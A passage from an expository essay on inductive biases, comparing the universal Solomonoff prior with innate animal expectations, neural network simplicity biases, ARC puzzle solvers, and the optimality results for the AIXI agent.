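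Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with pairs of artificial neural networks. The larger network performed a task, and the smaller one, which they called the genomic network, generated the larger one's connections. The genomic network took labels for two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. In each cycle, the researchers trained the larger network briefly, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connections, and used it to rebuild the larger network. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the task of recognising handwritten digits.

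| Task | Compression | Accuracy of the rebuilt network before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random connections would get about 10 per cent of the digits right. In the first row, 1,973 numbers replace 636,010, so almost everything the network needs to read digits has a short description.

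However, the compressed networks did not learn any faster. On the photographs, they improved just as an ordinary network does, but from a higher starting point. A network built from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random connections, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

Compression was more useful when the researchers kept only general features. They used the first layer of a network trained on photographs to start a network that learned to read house numbers. With a compressed copy of the layer, the new network reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for an exact copy. A simulated running animal with compressed connections also adapted faster when gravity increased by half. The uncompressed version had learned odd ways of moving, such as sliding on its back, that no longer worked.

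These results suggest that an inherited bias can give an animal a head start without making it a better learner, and that a preference for short descriptions helps to select the features worth inheriting. Shuvaev and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

$$J = E_0(G)+\gamma H(G)$$

G is the genome, E₀ is the error of the network before it learns anything, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily that information is penalized. The universal prior similarly trades length against accuracy, but it uses a different language. A genome's length is counted in instructions for growing a brain, and some biases may be much shorter in that language than in an ordinary programming language.

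### Simplicity in evolution

Evolution may favour short descriptions even when the size of the genome doesn't matter. In simulations by Johnston and colleagues, symmetric shapes appeared far more often than their share of the possible shapes would predict. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) describe this as a strong bias in the arrival of variation, which means that simple forms appear more often among mutants before natural selection has any effect. Random mutations resemble coin flips fed to a reference machine, with development as the machine.

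This bias could also speed up evolution. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, simulated evolution on grids of 0s and 1s and on some small biological examples. When mutations favoured simple results, evolution was faster than when all mutations were equally probable, and it tended to preserve useful structures once they had appeared. Presumably this works only when the target has some structure, since a preference for simplicity would not help to find a random grid.

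If the same bias affects the wiring of brains, innate expectations are probably simple too, at least in the language of development, which would help explain why an animal's biases and the universal prior might agree. But this inference is speculative. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* warns that clear evidence for a simplicity bias will be harder to find in the development of bodies than in molecules, where researchers have much more data.

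### Learning physics from video

If a general learner could acquire an infant's expectations from an infant's experience, nobody would need innate content to explain those expectations. Garrido and colleagues tested this with V-JEPA, a video network from Meta that is trained to predict an abstract representation of the hidden parts of a video instead of their exact pixels. The researchers then showed it pairs of possible and impossible videos, as in the infant experiments, and used its prediction error to measure surprise.

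V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys test, and in 66 and 62 per cent on two other tests, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70 per cent on IntPhys, although its training repeated that video for the equivalent of 30 years. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner does not need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. Their networks did little better than chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

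Later results are less encouraging. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. The model scored 50 per cent on IntPhys2, a newer test with more realistic lighting and moving cameras. A larger version trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored only 52 per cent, while people scored 96 per cent, so a shortage of video was not the only problem. Su and colleagues suggest that children may also learn from their own movements, which the videos do not record.

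Aw and colleagues had more success with a different training task, using 868 hours of video from 34 children. They gave their network one full frame and a tenth of the next, and trained it to predict the rest. The network had to get the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the few visible patches of the second. It got nearly everything right on a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, and a version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well. V-JEPA 2, a later version of Meta's network, did worse when trained on the same children's videos, as did Aw and colleagues' own network when they hid equal amounts of both frames.

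The training task was therefore an important bias. It made facts about how objects move easier to learn, without giving the network any information about objects. Aw and colleagues think children may inherit a small scaffold of this kind, consisting of an architecture, a learning algorithm and some fixed ways of using what they learn. On this view, babies are born with strong biases but little knowledge. Aw and colleagues argue that the scaffold would easily fit through the genomic bottleneck.

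None of the tests that Aw and colleagues used checks whether a network predicts that a hidden object will persist. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested this directly by hiding a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and examining its predictions for the hidden region. When the ball first disappeared, the prediction was closer to a world with the ball than to one without it in 92 per cent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, that share had fallen to zero. When the ball stayed still, the prediction was closer to the world with the ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average, compared with about 97 per cent for a simple copy of what was last visible.

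Xie and Alanwar easily added the missing expectation by training the network for 3,000 more steps on simple animations of balls in boxes. It then predicted that a ball would still be in its box in every test scene, up from 5 per cent of scenes before. The training also raised its score on IntPhys from 84 to 93 per cent, but training without any boxes raised the score just as much. A high IntPhys score, such as the 98 per cent that Garrido and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence that a network expects hidden objects to persist.

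The video experiments suggest that a learner can acquire much of intuitive physics, but that what it learns depends heavily on its training task and data. They also fit the earlier estimate that object permanence takes only a few hundred bits to describe. Even a bias this short can be missing from a network trained on more than a million hours of video.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet uses the importance of human priors to argue against any universal measure of intelligence. He distinguishes intelligence from skill at a particular task, which developers can give a system through built-in knowledge or training data. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring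 skills. Of two systems with similar priors and similar experience of unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up with more skill.

He then argues that people can generalise because of their innate priors. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem to show that every learner needs assumptions, and core knowledge to show what people assume. These assumptions suit some problems much better than others. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can also solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they have more trouble in three and can barely solve them in four.

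Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised and that the choice of which range of tasks matters is subjective. He therefore considers it unsound to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale such as the Legg-Hutter measure. He recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people, and building core knowledge into general AI systems.

The specialisation of human intelligence does not by itself rule out an absolute scale, because such a scale could simply give specialised learners low scores. The argument depends more on the claim that there is no objective way to weight the tasks. This is the problem of the reference machine again, and Chollet's own formal definition has it too. To measure how much generalisation a task requires, he divides two lengths:

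$$\frac{K(\text{shortest solution}\mid\text{best solution for the training data})}{K(\text{shortest solution})}$$

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows how much Chollet's formula for generalisation difficulty can depend on the programming language. Suppose the two description lengths in the formula are 1 bit and 100 bits, a ratio of 1/100. In a language where every description is a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task appears to require nearly the greatest possible generalisation. Gurevich does not defend a universal measure, and he thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really need this formula.

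Defenders of the universal prior can accept that people rely on innate priors and reply that these were learned through evolution. Hutter suggests that a person's prior is an objective prior updated on past experience, and the idea extends naturally to the experience of ancestors. Zador, who does not defend general-purpose learning, also describes evolution as extracting regularities from the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. A fair comparison would therefore update the universal prior on a record of those lives before testing it against a newborn. If the newborn's biases could be inferred from that record, few bits of the deficit would remain.

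Chollet's definition partly supports this reply. It takes priors into account, so a learner that reaches the same skill with fewer priors counts as more intelligent, and lacking core knowledge is a disadvantage but not a lack of intelligence. But the reply is little help to anyone building a machine, because no such record exists. The builder has to supply the biases or find other data that contains them.

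### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that people can solve using only core knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. One rule is to shrink a large object and give it the colour of some scattered dots. The original set had 400 puzzles for training, 400 for evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept secret, according to *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021).

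If a puzzle has three example answers, each a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible colours, those answers carry at most about 1,000 bits. Dominance therefore doesn't guarantee that Solomonoff induction will match, on one puzzle, a solver whose core knowledge takes more than 1,000 bits to describe. Over 400 such puzzles, the answers carry up to about 400,000 bits, and the learner has to make up for the missing knowledge only once.

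Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve each puzzle from its own data alone, by looking for a short description. In principle, their system, CompressARC, searches for the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with the missing answer filled in any way the program likes. The hope is that the shortest program will follow the puzzle's rule and so print the right answer. Since nobody can search all programs, CompressARC considers only those that feed random numbers into a small neural network, which then gives probabilities for the colour of each cell. It adjusts the network and the distribution of its input to minimise

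$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\text{log loss on the known grids}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to turn standard random input into the input that this puzzle requires. The second is the number needed to correct the network's errors. The formula has no term for the network's 76,000 weights, so L is only a rough guide to the length of a program.

Liao and Gu also built several symmetries into the network. Unless the input specifies otherwise, it treats all colours alike, ignores the order of the examples, and gives equal probability to a puzzle and its rotations and reflections. They added operations suited to the puzzles, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. With about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that CompressARC won third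 place in the competition's paper awards.

Liao and Gu compare it with other methods, although some of the scores come from different sets of puzzles:

| Method | What it trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Brute-force search through rules | Nothing | 40% |
| HRM, another neural network | ARC puzzles | 40.3% |
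| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

The difference between U-Net and CompressARC shows how much a learner with the right biases can get from one puzzle. It does not show how much of the improvement comes from short descriptions and how much from the symmetries, because U-Net had neither. Liao and Gu never trained CompressARC on the 400 training puzzles, but they used them to design its architecture, so some of the knowledge in those puzzles reached the network this way.

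In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on it in 2024 after learning from a vast amount of data, without anyone building in the four kinds of core knowledge. The universal prior would also have to acquire that knowledge from data. By Chollet's definition, however, the score alone does not make o3 more intelligent than a person who solves the same puzzles, because much of its skill came from the data its developers trained it on.

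## Comparing the prior with the biases of neural networks

Like any learner, a neural network needs an inductive bias to generalise from its training examples. Researchers have measured this bias in untrained networks, and we can compare it with the universal prior's preference for short programs.

### Drawing random networks

A network calculates its output from its inputs and a list of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them. To find the network's prior, researchers skip the training. They draw random weights many times and count how often the network computes each function.

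Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. If the two weights and the constant can each be 1 or −1, there are eight possible settings. Three of them give the function that is always 0, and one gives the function that is always 1. These are two of the sixteen possible functions, but half of the settings produce them.

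*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* applies the method to a unit with seven inputs. The unit's seven weights and one constant can each take one of eight values, so a computer can go through all 2²⁴ settings (about 17 million).

Larger networks have too many settings to list, but we can sample them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, drew 100 million random settings for a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 combinations, and a function assigns a binary output to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If all of them were equally probable, the sample would almost certainly contain no repeated functions.

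No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so Mingard and colleagues used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. Roughly, it divides a list into pieces that each extend something earlier in the list, and counts the pieces. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 needs very few pieces, while a random list needs many. If K̃(f) is the complexity of a function f by this measure, its probability P(f) roughly obeys

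$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where a and b are constants. Other measures of complexity give similar results. As with the shapes that evolution produces, this is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

### How strong the bias has to be

There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, these factors cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the bias were slightly weaker, with the probability of each function proportional to 2 to the power −0.8K, functions of complexity 100 would together be about 65,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

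Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias. In networks of the type they used, drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes complex functions more common. With a narrow range, the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a range eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much that the network nearly always produced a complex one.

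The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the other when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

They could also predict roughly how complex the functions found by training would be, using only the prior and the chance that a function fits the training data. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, its probability after m training examples is roughly proportional to

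$$P(f)\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For example, a function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. This amounts to a penalty of about 10 bits, so the function can still be chosen over the correct one if the prior favours it by more than that. This helps to explain why the network with the stronger bias often settled on a function simpler than the correct one.

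The pattern was similar for handwritten digits and small photographs, where networks with wider starting weights or more layers made more errors. These networks were too large for a full calculation, so the researchers used a rougher measure of complexity. They say their results address why large networks generalise at all, but not why one good network does better than another. The training procedure may add useful biases, for instance by helping a network learn features of the data.

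### Simplicity on unfamiliar data

A network built for one kind of data may succeed because of assumptions about that kind. In 2024, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether such a network also has a more general bias. They gave tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays to convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Each column of a table became a pixel, and the networks made good predictions even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection.

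Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its training examples. If the classifier takes K bits to describe and has n training examples, then with probability 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 99 per cent confidence, a classifier that can be described in 10,000 bits and is trained on a million examples will have an error rate on new data at most 6 percentage points higher than on its training data. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 59 points, which is nearly useless. The researchers compressed their trained networks and found that the bound accounted for most of the networks' performance on tabular data, even though the assumptions about images built into the networks were wrong for this data.

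They also measured the probability that language models give to sequences of numbers. They generated the sequences from formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than the smaller versions did.

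GPT-3 may have learned this preference from text that contains many simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. They had each model generate a binary sequence of ten symbols, and measured its complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The untrained models strongly favoured sequences with short blocks, and trained models favoured them even more. This is a fairly weak test of a preference for simplicity, because a model that only tended to repeat its last symbol would do well on it.

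### How much the universal prior loses

An untrained network's bias has a short description. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image network that takes only 280 characters, or 2,240 bits, to write with PyTorch, a standard library for building networks. Training the network on the examples seen so far and using it to predict the next label is a computable prediction method, so dominance applies. If the network, the library functions it uses and its training procedure take 100,000 bits altogether, then over a million pictures Solomonoff induction would lose at most an average of 0.1 bit per picture by starting without the network's bias. By comparison, each label carries about 10 bits if there are 1,000 equally common labels.

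*From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the standard error bound still holds when the learner predicts labels from pictures instead of predicting a single sequence. It also gives a weaker bound for a computable version of the method.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* uses singular learning theory to prove a more detailed result. This theory, based on theorems by Sumio Watanabe, covers models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. Suppose we model a coin's chance of landing heads as ½ + ab, where a and b are parameters between −½ and ½. If the coin is fair, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct. These settings form a cross, so a random setting is more likely to be nearly correct than if only a single point were correct.

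The theory measures this effect with a number λ, called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, which would be 1 for two parameters. For the fair coin it is only ½. If the data Xⁿ consists of n independent observations and the model meets certain conditions, the paper proves that

$$-\ln M(X^n)\le nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+\text{a bounded term}$$

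Here L_n(w₀) is the average loss of the best parameter setting w₀, and m is a whole number (2 for the fair coin) that also depends on the shape of the set of correct settings. The bounded term includes the length of the model's description and does not grow with n.

Suppose a model with a million parameters is fitted to a million observations. The term with λ would be about 10 million bits if the model were ordinary, but only 20,000 bits if λ were 1,000. The universal prior therefore also benefits from the model's hidden simplicity, once it has made up for the length of the model's description.

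The proof constructs a program that chooses a random parameter setting more and more precisely as it generates data. This program gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2, or 2.4 bits, of the average probability over all the model's settings. The program is one of those in the sum that defines M, so the bound follows from dominance. The result limits how much worse the universal prior can predict than an ideal Bayesian version of a network, but it does not show that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff induction.

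### What kind of simplicity?

A Lempel-Ziv measure detects repetition, but data can have a short description without being repetitive. A short program can generate the first million binary digits of π, but they contain no repetition that Lempel-Ziv compression could exploit, so the measure would rate them about as complex as coin flips. For this reason, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider standard compressors weak evidence about algorithmic simplicity. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* similarly argues that Lempel-Ziv measures behave much like entropy, a statistical measure of randomness.

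Sterkenburg makes the more general criticism that every predictor has a simplicity bias in some language, because we can always design a code that describes data in about as many bits as the predictor's log loss on it. Even a predictor that expects every pattern to break tomorrow favours short descriptions in such a code. So saying that a network prefers simple functions is informative only if we name the code.

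Sterkenburg applies this to the work of Mingard and colleagues, who treat their measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest exploring arguments for the optimality of Solomonoff induction. He accepts that a match between networks, a popular compressor and real data may be important. But he thinks that calling the networks' bias a version of "the" universal preference for simplicity adds nothing. For him, the useful question is which kinds of data a network's bias suits.

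The experiments support much of this criticism, but they are still informative. Nobody designed Lempel-Ziv compression to match neural networks, so the match could have failed. Weakening the bias also made the networks worse at learning simple functions, as expected if the bias matters. But in these tests, simple functions mostly had obvious regularities as well as short programs. When the short program was harder to detect, as with rule 30 and the six random letter tables, networks failed to find it.

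### Are language models Solomonoff predictors?

Some researchers make a stronger claim about language models. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), Young and Witbrock propose that transformers are limited approximations of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei argue that training a language model to predict text approximates the universal prior.

Wan and Mei turn a trained model into programs. A program that contains the model can rebuild a text x from a compressed code, and the better the model predicts x, the shorter the code. The sum that defines the universal prior M includes these programs, so they give a lower bound on M(x), and training raises this bound.

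Zenil and colleagues accept the lower limit but point out that M(x) may be much higher, because other programs may contribute most of its value. In a later version of Wan and Mei's argument, M(x) is assumed to be close to this limit. That seems doubtful for short texts, because a program that contains a large network's weights might be billions of bits long, while a page of 2,000 characters takes only 16,000 bits to store directly.

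The main argument of Zenil and colleagues concerns what training rewards. If P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the model's distribution, the average log loss is

$$H(P)+D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

H(P) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and D is the extra loss from the difference between Q and P. Training therefore pushes Q towards P. For a language model, P is mostly the distribution of text that people have written, and the formula has no term that weights programs by their length.

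A neural network and a Solomonoff predictor could still make similar predictions. If P is computable, a Solomonoff predictor given enough of the same text would also come close to P. The two are more likely to differ on unfamiliar data, so tests on unusual sequences are more informative.

Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a mixture over 177,591 simple programs, such as those that repeat a short block, weighted by description length. The mixture also gives a weight of 0.1 to a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. Dominance means that the mixture's total log loss can never exceed the counting predictor's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

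Every language model did worse than this on at least one sequence of 24 digits. When each model was scored on its worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting predictor, the median model 36.5 bits, and the worst model 128 bits. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at around 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

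The limit of 3.32 bits follows from the weight of 0.1 that the researchers chose. If a program for the counting predictor took 100 bits on a plain reference machine, dominance would allow Solomonoff induction to fall 100 bits behind it. The models that kept falling further behind are therefore better evidence than those that only exceeded the 3.32-bit limit. Even this evidence is limited, because many of the models gave substantial probability to symbols other than the three digits, and the researchers had to rescale the digits' probabilities. Some of their other results changed when they put spaces between the digits.

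The largest model in the test had 35 billion parameters. Zenil and colleagues say that recent systems such as Fable and Astra also build explicit models, which makes them better but still limited candidates for this kind of induction.

Another of their experiments separates a preference for short programs from knowledge of the right kind of program. They took 48 sequences generated by four families of simple rules, and had each method predict the next 64 bits of a sequence from the first 16. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits was right 54 per cent of the time. Averaging over all the rules that fitted the data was right 65 per cent of the time when rules with shorter descriptions counted more, and 75 per cent when all the rules counted equally. The advantage over the transformer therefore came from knowing the four families. However, the researchers had chosen ambiguous sequences,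 with equal numbers from each family, which may have favoured equal weighting.

Sterkenburg's criticism of approximation also applies to this dispute. Take a predictor that always expects the next bit to differ from the last. We can build a universal machine that runs this predictor if its first input bit is 1, and imitates an ordinary universal machine only if its input starts with a thousand 0s. If we approximate Solomonoff induction on this machine using only programs shorter than 1,000 bits, we get only the predictor we started with. We can do the same with a transformer or any other computable method.

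The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore testable only when someone specifies the machine and the limits on computation in advance. Zenil and colleagues do something similar by listing their programs and description lengths, so their test can fail, but its results apply only to that list.

### Training on random programs

If training makes a network match its data, researchers can teach it the universal prior by generating the data from that prior. In the earlier example of a 3-bit program and a 10-bit one, random inputs would produce the shorter program 128 times as often. A network that minimises its log loss on the outputs will therefore learn to predict as Solomonoff induction does.

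In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and other networks on the outputs of programs for universal machines. They concluded that this data can teach networks general strategies for prediction. Researchers have to limit how long each program runs, so the networks learn from an approximation to the universal prior.

Young and Witbrock report that the transformers often did best on sequences no longer than those in training, but were often the worst of all the networks on longer ones. They suggest that this may come from how the transformers represented positions, since their training included no positions beyond 256.

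Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this line of research in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that a network trained on many kinds of sequences learns to infer the process that generated a new sequence as it reads it. With rich enough training data, such a network can approach Solomonoff induction in the theoretical limit.

### Does it help with natural data?

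Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) suggests that random programs can teach a network something useful about our world. Bloem put random data through random computations and trained networks on the results. The networks could then make useful predictions about real data, including text and code, and larger networks did better. The training also helped when he went on to train the networks on real data.

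*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of artificial training data. The first is a version of the universal prior, with programs made of randomly chosen instructions. The second uses random grammars that build sequences from nested parts, which gives it a compositional bias. The third is self-play, in which one network writes programs and another learns to predict their output. The network that writes the programs earns a reward when they help the other continue its recent progress.

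The networks were never trained on natural data, but were tested on text, code, pictures, music and speech. Those trained on the fixed universal prior improved much more slowly with extra computation than those trained by self-play. Training on the grammars gave the best results on text and code, while self-play was better on pictures, music and speech. Networks trained by self-play could also learn tasks such as reversing a string from a few examples, which those trained on the fixed prior mostly could not.

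The researchers recorded when self-play first produced some familiar kinds of number sequence, and estimated how long the fixed prior would take:

| Sequence | First round in self-play | Expected first round with the fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1, 3, 5, 7) | 0 | about 105 |
| Geometric (1, 3, 9, 27) | 256 | more than 53,000 |
| Fibonacci (1, 1, 2, 3, 5) | 512 | more than 53,000 |
| Quadratic (9, 25, 59, 111) | 512 | more than 53,000 |

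No sequence of the last three kinds was found among 164 million programs sampled from the fixed prior, so all the programs for Fibonacci sequences together probably have a weight below 2⁻²⁵. An exact Solomonoff predictor could quickly overcome this low weight, because each number is 8 bits and four numbers therefore provide 32 bits of evidence against the idea that the sequence is random. But a network that learns from samples may never see an example. The fixed prior's poor results are mainly evidence that sampling from it is inefficient, and much weaker evidence against its exact predictions.

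The comparison gives critics a good practical argument, because a built-in expectation of nested parts helped with language and simply drawing programs from the universal prior was a poor substitute. It also supports Sterkenburg's doubts that approximating the prior is useful advice, because the choice of programs mattered so much. But self-play searched the same universal language without any built-in expectation of grammar, and did better than the grammars outside text and code. The researchers used results on text and DNA to choose training settings, and all the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

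Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by separating general structure from facts about a particular world. They write a network's loss as

$$\text{loss}=e+a\,N^{-\alpha}+b\,W^{-\beta}+c\,G^{-\gamma}$$

N is the number of parameters, W is the amount of information about the particular world, and G is the amount of general structure, such as copying and recursion. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase G but not W. For example, a network can't learn English vocabulary through self-play and has to get it from people or their writing. The networks' losses still fell at rates similar to those of networks trained directly on natural data. The researchers cautiously suggest that general structure may account for an important part of what networks normally learn from natural data.

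## Deciding which uses of AIXI the objection affects

The number of missing bits bounds the damage a poor prior does to a predictor, but not to an agent, because an agent may never take the action that would correct a false belief.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show how bad the damage can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start with a policy, which is a rule that picks an action after any history, and construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. The policy can be a very poor one, as long as a computer can carry it out. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the construction has three steps:

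1. Take any ordinary universal prior over environments, ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the agent's first departure from the policy, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Choose a small number ε and mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture still gives some weight to every environment that ξ includes, so it is a universal prior too. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

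Suppose ε is 0.01, so the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of ν. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds don't change. The agent therefore remains about 99 per cent sure that any departure would end its rewards for good. Even if departing earned the maximum reward in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, its expected value would be less than 0.01. AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

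In the earlier example, the best of the five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. If the policy is always to play machine 3, and machine 3 is one of the poor ones, AIXI will play it forever. It will correctly learn that machine 3 pays out 25 per cent of the time, because its predictions about the rewards of its own policy converge to the truth, but it will never learn how often the other four pay out.

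The same prior can make an agent lose nearly all of its reward, but it would be almost harmless to a predictor. By dominance, the predictor's total log loss would be at most 7.6 bits more than with ξ, which is less than one character of text. On histories that follow the policy, the difference is less than 1 bit.

Leike and Hutter think we should regard the machines behind such priors as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes them unnatural. Müller's U_bad contains a million random bits, which makes it difficult for other machines to imitate. But the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one when ε is 0.01. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. We could require that a machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short programs, but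 then, as Leike and Hutter point out, someone has to choose the standard machine.

Nobody would give AIXI this prior on purpose, but it matters because defenders of AIXI often leave the reference machine unspecified. Any guarantee they give must then hold for every universal prior, including this one.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Grigoryan's claim that AIXI's regret per step approaches zero in every computable environment fails even without a dogmatic prior. In one computable environment, an agent first chooses between a left door that leads to a reward of 1 at every step and a right door that leads to a reward of 0 at every step. In a second computable environment, the rewards are swapped. An agent that has seen nothing yet has to open the same door in both. In one of them it then loses a full unit of reward at every step, so no agent's regret per step can approach zero in both.

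A fairer standard would measure how far the agent falls short of the best it could still achieve from its present position, so irreversible early mistakes no longer count. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that even by this standard, no agent's shortfall is sure to approach zero in every computable environment. If we also average the shortfall over time, it does approach zero in all of them for an agent called BayesExp, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that this is not true of AIXI.

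BayesExp succeeds because an extra rule makes it explore, which means it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because once nothing it does can make any difference, it is doing as well as it can. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that the standard is a good definition of optimal behaviour.

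A Bayesian agent approaches the best possible performance if its prior covers just the environments where no mistake is permanent and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent must also look further and further ahead as it gets older. The real world is not in this class of environments, because some mistakes, such as walking off a cliff or swallowing poison, are permanent.

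Another of AIXI's supposed merits is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, including the policy of doing nothing. Any rival that does better than a given policy somewhere must choose a different action after some history. We can define an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in this environment, which is on the list because it is computable.

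One theorem still holds, which is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward according to its own prior. But it holds equally for the AIXI that plays machine 3 forever.

### A score for every agent

The Legg-Hutter measure turns that theorem into a definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", according to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The formal version gives an agent π the score

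$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit, and V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The agent's score is a weighted sum of these expected rewards, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. An agent that plays one game perfectly but can do nothing else gains almost no score from that skill if the game's rules take 1,000 bits to describe. AIXI has the highest possible score, as long as it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

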